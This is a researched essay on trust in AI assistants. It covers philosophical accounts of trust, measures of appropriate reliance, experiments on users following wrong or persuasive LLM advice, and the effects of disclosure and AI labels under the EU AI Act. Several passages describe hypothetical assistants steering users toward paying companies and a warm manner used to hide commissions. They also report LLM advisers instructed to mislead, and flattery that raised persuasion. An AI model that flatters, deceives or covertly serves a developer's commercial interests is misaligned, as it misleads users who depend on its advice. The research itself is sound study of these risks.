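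### "I trust the AI" and "I trust the moon"

People who have never read philosophy seem comfortable with the idea of trusting AI. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not to say that they trust the moon or the number five. The researchers take this as evidence that people see AI, like other social agents, as something that can have good intentions and be trusted.

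The finding counts against the idea that "I trust the AI" is nonsense to ordinary speakers. But the moon is an easy comparison, because hardly anyone gives the moon a task at which it could fail. A calculator or a climbing rope would be a harder test. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, and no reader would take this to mean that a stile might have bad intentions. If people find "I trust my calculator" just as natural as "I trust the AI", then their comfort with the second phrase is little evidence that they think of AI as a social agent.

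The sentence can also mean several things. Everett and colleagues point out that a speaker may mean that an AI works well, that it is sincere, or that they would depend on it when unsure. They add that philosophers could be right about the concept of trust even if people treat AI as something they can trust. How people use the word can show what they mean and expect, but not that an AI system meets those expectations.

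Some philosophers respond by separating two kinds of trust. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Both involve reliance, risk and ethical principles, but their ethical requirements differ. Zanotti and colleagues, for instance, think trust in AI requires fairness, transparency and privacy instead of goodwill.

Song and colleagues object that people, not algorithms, protect privacy and answer for mistakes. They also complain that Ryan's view makes justified trust in AI unattainable in fields such as medicine, where trust is essential. Even if that consequence is regrettable, it doesn't show that his view is false. Their point about who protects privacy is stronger, because it suggests that anyone assessing trust in an assistant must also consider the people behind it.

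### Two targets and two grounds

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) say in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users may trust the assistant, its developer or both, and that in each case the trust should rest on competence and *alignment*. By alignment they mean that the assistant or developer suits the user's values and interests.

The assistant could therefore mismanage the widower's savings in several ways. It might miscalculate his tax, or calculate it correctly but pursue higher returns when he wants safety. The developer might not know enough about pensions to test it properly, or might be highly competent but have designed it to favour funds that pay for preferential treatment. Manzini and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend, but it tends to book flights and hotels with companies that have paid for access.

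They accept that an AI system can't truly betray anyone, but still think we can speak of trusting one. They argue that users trust it partly through its developers, that many users experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know the system is a machine, and that opaque and autonomous systems create the uncertainty that trust involves. The last argument is weak by itself, because the weather is also uncertain, but as Nguyen notes, farmers whose crops fail for lack of rain are disappointed, not betrayed. The argument about developers is more convincing, and Ryan could accept it, since he allows that we can trust people and perhaps organisations.

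Users can't easily judge any of this for themselves, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers should test how people actually use an assistant as well as what it can do.
- **Organisational practice.** They should publish their principles, set up internal reviews, and have teams independent of the builders test the models.
- **Outside governance.** Regulators, auditors and professional bodies should check the developers' work and give users a way to seek redress.

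Each level makes up for weaknesses in the others. Tests can't cover everything users will do, so a company also needs to monitor its assistant after release. But the company has commercial interests, and Manzini and colleagues note that firms can improve their reputation immediately by signing up to principles and often suffer little for breaking them. That is a good reason for outside checks, and it comes from a team who all worked at Google, which develops its own assistant. Outside checks are harder when one company builds the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant, because each may blame the other for a failure.

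Good evidence also reduces the need for trust. If an auditor has shown that the assistant takes no commissions, the widower needn't take the developer's word for it. Manzini and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it surely is when his savings are at stake.

They don't explain how to weigh a strength in one area against a weakness in another. Song and colleagues propose minimum standards for the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding legal and social system. On their view, greater accuracy can't make an assistant from a dishonest company trustworthy. These standards rule out some bad trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how high to set them.

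### Trust with the right cause

Users may trust an assistant for a bad reason even when it deserves trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by tying trust to a *contract*, a stated behaviour that the user expects of the system, such as flagging every dangerous combination of common medicines. The user trusts the assistant if she believes it will uphold the contract and accepts that she is vulnerable if it doesn't. The assistant is trustworthy if it can uphold the contract, and her trust is *warranted* only if the assistant's trustworthiness causes it.

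Suppose two sisters use this assistant, which is very good at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines. Edith trusts it after comparing its answers with the leaflets in her medicine cabinet for a month. Dora trusts it because she likes its calm voice. The assistant is trustworthy, but only Edith's trust is warranted, because she would trust it less if an update made it worse. Her comparisons would turn up mistakes, while Dora would hear the same voice and keep trusting it.

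Ryan would probably say that the sisters rely on the assistant but don't trust it, because the contract requires no motive. But we can apply the same test to reliance by asking whether people would rely on a system less if it got worse. Designers can therefore use the test whether they call the attitude trust or reliance. It is only a partial test of appropriate reliance, however, because Edith could have excellent grounds for trusting the assistant in general and still follow one of its rare wrong answers.

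### Feeling trust that nothing can return

Dora's attitude raises a practical concern even if Ryan is right about the word "trust". She feels at ease with the assistant as she might with a kind nurse, but it may feel no kindness toward her. Learning that it is a machine might not change how she feels. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that people form emotional bonds with AI systems even when they know the systems are AI.

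Jones's comparison with fear suggests that Dora is making a mistake. If her attitude involves expecting a response that the assistant can't give, it is unfitting, like a fear of harmless spiders. But an unfitting feeling needn't do harm. Manzini and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor's friendly manner might help a young user work with it on her calculus without misleading her about its competence or alignment. It would be harsh to tell her not to like the tutor.

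Baier's moral test helps separate this case from worse ones. The girl might still like the tutor if she learned that its designers made it friendly to keep her practising. But the widower would probably stop trusting his assistant if he learned that a company had given it a warm manner so that he wouldn't ask about commissions. He could also justifiably resent the company, because it had a choice and can answer for what it did.

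Users can therefore feel trust in an assistant without doing anything wrong, but they shouldn't treat its kindness as evidence that it is right. A friend's kindness is some reason to expect them to take care over our affairs, because both often have the same source. But a developer can give the same kind manner to an accurate assistant and a poor one. Ana's fondness for her assistant did her no harm because she rang the pharmacist anyway.

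## How well do users match their reliance to an assistant's accuracy?

To find out whether people rely on assistants appropriately, researchers have to observe how people respond to both right and wrong answers. A researcher who had only asked Ana whether she trusted her assistant would have guessed wrong about what she did.

### What people report and what they do

Everett and colleagues separate three things that psychologists often call trust. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a user's judgement of an assistant's qualities, such as its accuracy. The *attitude of trust* is the user's willingness to depend on the assistant, and *trusting behaviour* is actually depending on it, for example by taking its advice. In the standard psychological model, the judgement leads to the attitude, which leads to the behaviour.

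Questionnaires tend to mix the judgement with the attitude. The same scale may ask whether people trust ChatGPT and whether they find it reliable. Everett and colleagues think the two are hard to separate, because a good opinion of a system's performance is part of what people mean by trusting it. But someone may think an assistant is very accurate and still be unwilling to let it handle her savings, and her combined score would not show this.

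People's behaviour can differ from the trust they report. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes are high. Conversely, in a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed an AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The correlation does not show whether the advice they followed was right.

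In 1995 the management scholar Daniel McAllister drew a distinction that many questionnaires still use. *Cognition-based trust* rests on evidence that a colleague is competent and dependable, while *affect-based trust* rests on an emotional bond and a sense that the colleague cares. McAllister was distinguishing what trust is based on, whereas philosophers such as Karen Jones were arguing about what kind of state it is. High scores for cognition-based trust don't show that trust is a belief, because a colleague's good record could produce an optimism that then affects how a person interprets new evidence.

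### Two ratios

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then letting them answer again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a step-by-step procedure like this.

From the results, Max Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the advice.
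- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the first answer.

Suppose Nina answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant's help. On 40 of them, her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. She switches on 30 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. On another 20, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her answer on 8 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. On the last 40, she and the assistant agree and she keeps all her answers, 35 of which are right.

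Oscar and Peter answer the same questions, and their first answers happen to match Nina's.

| | Switched to right advice | Kept right answer against wrong advice | Final answers agreeing with the assistant | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 82 | 73 |
| Oscar | 38 of 40 (0.95) | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 82 | 89 |
| Peter | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 82 | 69 |

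All three agree with the assistant 82 times and might all give it five out of seven on a trust questionnaire. But Oscar is good at spotting wrong advice, and Peter can't spot it at all. Peter follows 70% of the right advice he disagrees with and 70% of the wrong advice, as he might if he chose at random. When someone follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, the two ratios add up to 1. Nina's add up to 1.15, so she is only slightly better than Peter at telling right advice from wrong.

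Averages can mislead in real experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement came from following right advice more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Averaging the two ratios could have hidden both effects.

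### What could the user have known?

Oscar may simply know more than Nina. If she can't tell wrong advice from right, it seems harsh to blame her for following it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It defines a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she follows the advice when it differs from her own answer. Nina followed it in 42 of 60 disagreements, so her reliance level is 0.70.

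Suppose Nina can use only the topic to decide whether to follow the assistant. Of the 60 disagreements, 45 concern facts and 15 are puzzles. The assistant is right in 36 of the disagreements about facts but only 4 of the puzzles, so her best policy is to follow it on facts and keep her own answers on puzzles. She would then have 82 correct answers: 36 on facts, 11 on puzzles, and the 35 on which she and the assistant were both right. Always following the assistant would give her 75, so her own judgement can add at most 7.

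Nina got 73 right, 9 below the best she could expect. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall into two parts. The ideal reliance level is 45/60, or 0.75, and Nina kept her own answer on three more questions than that. Even if those three had all been about facts, where the assistant is right 80% of the time and she is right 20% of the time, she would have lost an expected 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 correct answers. This is her *reliance loss*. She lost the other 7.2 by following and rejecting advice on the wrong questions, which is her *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the 7 correct answers that good judgement could have added, so that different experiments can be compared.

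By the usual way of counting errors, Nina seems mainly to have over-relied, because she followed wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times. Yet she followed the assistant less often than the best policy requires. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, but most of their errors come from accepting its mistakes.

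The split is useful because the remedies differ. An accuracy figure may be what someone needs if they misjudge how often an assistant is right, but someone who can't tell which answers to doubt may need clearer information or a stronger reason to look closely. The benchmark also allows for bad luck. Even with the best policy, Nina would have accepted nine wrong answers about facts, because she couldn't have spotted them from anything she knew.

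### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an assistant's track record. (The first author is the psychologist Cameron Jones, not the philosopher Karen Jones.) In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for one of the answers, whether or not it was correct.

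Over the first four conversations, which established the adviser's record, a *helpful* adviser argued for the right answer every time, a *mixed* one half the time, and an *unhelpful* one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
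|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure, advice right half the time | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: as in Experiment 1 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right, advice always wrong | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: as above | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, advice right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: as above, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Each percentage is the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer on the final question. With feedback, people relied much more on a language model whose earlier answers had been right. Without feedback, the model's earlier accuracy made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. Experiment 3 is the better evidence that feedback caused the change in reliance, because its participants were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, while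 Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students.

However, everyone who followed the final advice in Experiment 3 over-relied on it, because that advice was always wrong. Among people with a helpful adviser, 67% of those who had received feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues had not planned to test this difference, and no group had more than 61 people. But the difference makes sense, because the feedback had taught people that their adviser was good. They were in the same position as Edith, who had excellent reasons to trust her assistant and could still follow one of its rare mistakes.

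Feedback therefore helped people match their reliance to the adviser's record, which is *calibration*, but it did not necessarily help them judge its current answer. To measure this, Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the final ones from Experiments 1, 2 and 4. In these conversations, an adviser's record could not be confused with the truth of its current claim. When a language model disagreed with participants, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. In Schemmer's terms, their relative AI reliance was 0.81 and their relative self-reliance was 0.29. These add up to 1.10, slightly less than Nina's total.

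People were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong advice when they were confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that right advice was only about one percentage point more persuasive than wrong advice for people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive for people who were 90% confident. But people often consult assistants about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

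Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time. The researchers called both "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

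The human advisers were other participants, who had no special knowledge and often argued against their own answers, so the results don't show that people trust AI more than human experts. The advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Some defended a true answer with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. These weaknesses may also explain why people still rated human advisers who had given four correct answers as less reliable than language models with the same record.

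Participants sometimes judged an adviser more accurately than they relied on it. In Experiment 2, participants who had no feedback followed the helpful and unhelpful advisers about equally, even though they judged that the helpful one had been wrong less often. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants had just followed the unhelpful adviser when they were asked how likely they would be to follow it in real life, and they rated that likelihood 2.5 out of 7. The rating may be low partly because they gave it after learning the answer to the last question. They thought the adviser's failure was about as likely to be an honest error as the result of an instruction to mislead them.

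### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Jones and colleagues asked their language models to be as persuasive as possible, which ordinary assistants are not supposed to be. In a more ordinary setting, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

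Participants could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 people had access to it and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

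Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how common it is. Many people reach the same wrong answers unaided, and the researchers did not ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so some who followed the AI may have already made the same mistake. A person who checked the explanation carefully and still found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

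Accuracy is a better measure of how much harm the wrong answers did. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the assistant thus raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. Although the assistant was wrong half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly more than people working alone. They were also more confident than people working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), and those who got more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

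In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was therefore 34.5 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the control group, so they were better at judging when to follow the advice. But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and because they received both money and feedback, it isn't clear from this study how much each contributed.

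Feedback may have helped more here because people can check the answer to a puzzle about a bat and a ball by adding up the prices. Once they knew the assistant made mistakes, they had a reason to do so. It is much harder to check the assistant's answer to one of the questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments, whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball.

Across all three studies, people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire were more likely to follow wrong answers. This may not show that trust causes overreliance, because participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles and may partly have been describing what they had just done.

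### Flattery and confident wording

Users who can't check an answer and don't know the assistant's record have to rely on other cues. Jones and colleagues looked for such cues in 3,563 conversations, which they used another language model to label. When a language model disagreed with a participant, it was more likely to persuade them in conversations where it flattered them. Flattery multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 1.5. If 70% of participants would have been persuaded without flattery, about 78% would be persuaded with it.

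A model might flatter people because they are already starting to agree, so the researchers also analysed its opening message alone, controlling for the participant's starting position. Flattery in that message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, and none of the other labelled tactics predicted success there. This makes it more likely that flattery works, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could establish that. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because people still usually followed GPT-5, which flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

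Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own but were no harder to persuade.

People also rely more on answers that are worded confidently. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints results from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the rest or look the answer up themselves. Depending on the subject, they chose to use the AI's answer 83% to 90% of the time when the wording was confident, 50% to 60% when it was moderately confident, and 6% to 15% when it was doubtful. Relying on confident wording is sensible if assistants sound sure only when they are likely to be right, but the advisers in Jones and colleagues'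 experiments also sounded sure when they were not likely to be right.

Wang and Hu tested whether researchers could save time by using language models to simulate users. In their most controlled test, the best of the four models differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, so for now researchers studying how people rely on assistants still have to recruit people.

### An attitude or a reasonable expectation?

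Participants tended to rely heavily on the language models from the start, and without feedback they didn't become more cautious. On Karen Jones's account, this may be because people who approach an assistant with optimism overlook or excuse its mistakes. But participants may simply have believed that assistants usually get such questions right. That would have been reasonable, since the models gave wrong answers because the researchers had told them to. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

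Some of the reliance may not have been trust of either kind, because a person convinced by an argument isn't taking anyone's word for it. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without an argument. On the final question, 17% of them adopted its answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. People who saw hints also learned from feedback, following a hint 25% of the time if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. They are unlikely to have grown fond of a one-line message, so at least some of this learning probably didn't require an emotional attitude.

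The failure to learn without feedback is weaker evidence for an affective attitude than it first appears. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, always on questions where she felt sure of her answer. Helpful advisers agreed with her correct answers and disputed her mistakes, while unhelpful advisers did the reverse. Because she felt sure each time, the two patterns looked the same to her. Even a perfect reasoner who couldn't detect flaws in the arguments would have had no grounds for trusting one adviser more than the other.

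Participants detected some of the false answers. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet they didn't follow the unhelpful adviser any less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Karen Jones might say that optimism had kept them from drawing that conclusion. Or they may have drawn it only weakly, since each had disagreed with the adviser just twice before the final question.

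People who kept following an adviser after feedback had exposed four mistakes in a row may have been reasonable if they also considered their experience of other assistants. Suppose a student's experience of other assistants counts as much as 20 past answers, of which 19 were right. After four failures by a new adviser, the total is 19 out of 24, or 79%. She should still follow the advice if she has hardly any idea of the answer herself, as in Experiment 1. After four successes, the total would be 23 out of 24, or 96%. On this view, people should rely on both advisers, but more on the helpful one, which is roughly what happened.

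A different student might think that an assistant either works and is right 95% of the time, or is broken and is right 10% of the time. Even if she starts out 95% sure that it works, four failures in a row should leave her almost certain that it is broken. The participants had some reason to think this way, because the researchers had warned them that the adviser might be wrong and that the study involved deception. Whether the same behaviour is sensible or stubborn therefore depends on what people believed beforehand, which the researchers did not ask.

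Before each piece of advice, a better experiment would have participants give their own answer, say how sure they were of it, and estimate the chance that the assistant would be right. It would pay them for accurate estimates. If they followed the advice about as often as their confidence and estimates justified, there would be no need to suppose that emotion also affected their decisions. If they followed it more often, something else would be affecting them, such as a feeling about the assistant or the politeness that Dunning and colleagues found among strangers.

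To test whether an attitude changes how people read evidence, researchers could give one group an assistant with a warm manner and another group a plain one. They would adjust the assistants' track records until each group estimated its assistant's accuracy at 80%, then show everyone the same ambiguous failure, such as an answer that contradicts an old textbook. If only the estimates matter, both groups should lower them by about the same amount. If Karen Jones is right, and the warm manner has produced the attitude she describes, the warm group should be quicker to blame the textbook, as Martin was quicker to think of the cupboard's flimsy lock. Keren could explain this result too, because he thinks that believing someone is trustworthy can be a reason to set aside evidence against them. The result would therefore count against the view that trust is only an estimate, but not against every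 doxastic account.

Finally, the researchers could announce that the assistant has the same name and manner but now runs on a new model that is right only 30% of the time. On two-option questions, that is worse than guessing, so anyone who believes the announcement should immediately stop following the assistant's advice. People who lower their estimate to 30% but still follow the advice would resemble the nervous passenger who believes flying is safe but is still afraid. Habit could also keep people following the advice, so the researchers would need to check that people who had used the plain assistant just as often found it easier to stop.

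## Does disclosure make reliance more appropriate?

*Disclosure* means telling users something about a system. A company might disclose that an assistant now runs on a worse model, that an AI is involved at all, how the AI reached an answer, how accurate or sure it is, or who made it and what they stand to gain. People often call all of these "transparency", but they have very different effects.

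If trust is a belief, a disclosure should work by changing the user's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. How far the estimate should move depends on how much the disclosure's frequency differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. It expresses doubt in 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a user who reads an answer that expresses doubt should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, which gives 0.8 to 1, or 44%. After a confident answer, she should multiply them by 0.9/0.5, which gives 7.2 to 1, or 88%, so the wording helps her decide which answers to check.

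If the words "AI can make mistakes" appear under every answer, they accompany right and wrong answers equally often, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. A user who had thought the assistant infallible might become more careful, but she wouldn't know which answers to doubt. Facts about a system as a whole can improve calibration, but to tell good answers from bad ones, people need their own knowledge or some sign that differs between the two.

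If trust is an affective attitude, a disclosure may also change how people feel about a system, and that change may not match the information disclosed.

### AI labels

On a doxastic account, an AI label should matter only if people think an AI does the job better or worse than whoever they had assumed was doing it. In practice, labels often put people off. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys recent economic experiments, including a field experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a voice chatbot spoke to drivers on a large truck-sharing platform. When the chatbot said at the start that it was an AI, the drivers' response rate fell by 11%, and they became less inclined to accept orders.

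The drivers learned nothing about the orders on offer from the announcement. Some may still have had a sensible reason to hang up, such as expecting a chatbot to be no help if something went wrong with a load. But to show that reliance became more appropriate, a fall in responses isn't enough. We would also need to know whether the orders they turned down were worse than the ones they took. Xu and colleagues also found that the announcement put drivers off less when the chatbot's speech included fillers like "um". Fillers are no evidence about an order either, so the drivers seem to have been reacting partly to what the chatbot was like to talk to.

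Labels can lower people's opinion of something that hasn't changed. Irlenbusch describes a study in which listeners liked AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned where it came from. They then liked it less and would pay less for it. That reaction may be reasonable, since people can care who made a song, as parents care who made a drawing. There is less obvious reason to care who answered a tax question, provided the answer is right.

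Disclosure can also make people more willing to take part. In an experiment on recruitment for technology jobs, Avery and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would assess them. This raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may have expected an AI to be less biased than a human recruiter. If so, their response roughly fits a doxastic account of trust, though whether their expectation was correct depends on the system.

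Labels don't seem to protect people from bad advice. In a study that Irlenbusch also covers, Leib and colleagues gave people AI-generated advice that encouraged dishonesty. People followed it to a similar extent whether or not they knew it came from an AI. Advice to be dishonest is a special case, because people may welcome an excuse, but the result is evidence against the idea that the word "AI" is enough to make users cautious.

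Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, found a case where labels did help. They adapted the trust game so that a player with 10 points could question two candidates and then invest with one of them or with neither. Any points invested were tripled, and the candidate chose how many to return. Human candidates returned 11 or 12 points on average, while bots running on the language model GPT-4o returned about 19.

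Without labels, players chose people and bots about equally often. They underestimated the bots and gradually came to expect too much of the people, apparently because they credited the people with the bots' generosity. With labels, players who invested chose the person 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five. On average, they missed out on 2.7 points by choosing badly, compared with 3.9 for players without labels. They still underestimated the bots at the end, but less than before.

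The labels helped because the bots were better partners and players saw what the candidates returned after each round, so they could track bots and people separately. Someone who uses a single assistant can't sort its answers this way, because they all carry the same label.

### People who admit to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied a different kind of trust, in *people* who say they have used AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People who often used AI themselves reacted in the same way. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the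 work or that the AI had only proofread it.

These results provide little evidence about reliance on AI. A student might believe the AI's grades are perfectly accurate and still think less of a professor who hands over a job students expect her to do herself. On Hawley's account this is reasonable, because the professor may have failed to meet a commitment even if every grade is correct.

In the experiments, trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people admitted it, but people can still have an incentive to hide it if exposure is unlikely. Suppose admitting it lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20 points, and being found out lowers it by 40. If the chance of being found out is below one half, she loses less trust on average by keeping quiet. An honest designer would then lose clients to rivals who used the same software and said nothing. A rule that makes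 everyone disclose could remove this disadvantage, at least if somebody enforces it.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union now has rules of this kind in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. Providers needn't do this where it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

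Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric features. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

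The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that people who know they are talking to an AI can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". This is plausible for a helpline caller who had mistaken the AI's voice for a person's. But people who open an AI assistant generally know what it is, so the label doesn't help them further. Article 50 doesn't require providers to tell users how often an assistant is right, how uncertain an answer is, or who profits from its recommendations. It doesn't replace the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

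None of this makes Article 50 a bad law, because people may have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, whatever they do with the knowledge. Irlenbusch similarly argues that knowing the source may matter for legitimacy but isn't enough for calibration.

### Who made it, and what they gain

On Hardin's account, trust depends on whether someone has an interest in looking after our interests. This implies that users should care a great deal about who made an assistant, and that the widower should want to know that his assistant's developer earns commission on certain funds. But the form of the disclosure matters. If he learns only that the developer takes commissions, he may start to doubt everything the assistant tells him, including its tax advice, where the developer has nothing to sell. A notice beside each fund that pays commission lets him see which recommendations to examine.

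There is little direct evidence on whether this works with AI assistants. The nearest is from *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, in which Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students in a university databases course an assignment and a tutor based on GPT-4. Before using the tutor, some students read its full *system prompt*, the normally hidden instructions that set out its role. Others read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. All the students had answered a difficult question alone and could now revise their answers with the tutor's help.

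On average, the students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, and their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Neither disclosure noticeably protected them from the tutor's mistakes, though confidence rose less among those who read the system prompt than among those who read the unrelated text. Reading about the tutor's goals gave students no evidence that it could meet them, but it made them expect more help, and their opinion of the tutor's helpfulness fell further after they used it.

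This is only a partial test, because nobody stood to gain from misleading the students. An adviser who earns commissions does stand to gain, and disclosing them may work better for an assistant than for a human. Dunning and colleagues pointed to clients who found it awkward to refuse an adviser who had just admitted a conflict of interest. Users who don't mind offending a machine should find it easier to act on the disclosure.

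### A market full of lemons

Accuracy figures look more promising, since they bear directly on whether to rely on a system. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of AI systems to see what people would do with different amounts of information. Some of the systems were *lemons*, the economists' term for products with hidden defects.

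The 330 participants judged whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person made 30 decisions and earned 30 coins for every correct one. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct, but the pool of systems then changed, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

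Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. In the *no disclosure* groups, participants saw only the systems' names. In the *partial disclosure* groups, they also saw how accurate each system had been in tests. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which had learned from poor data and failed outside the tests. Participants could therefore be sure that a low-scoring system was a lemon, but not that a high-scoring one was good. A further group of 30 people, with nine lemons among their ten systems, got *full disclosure*. They saw the quality of each system's data as well as its accuracy, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

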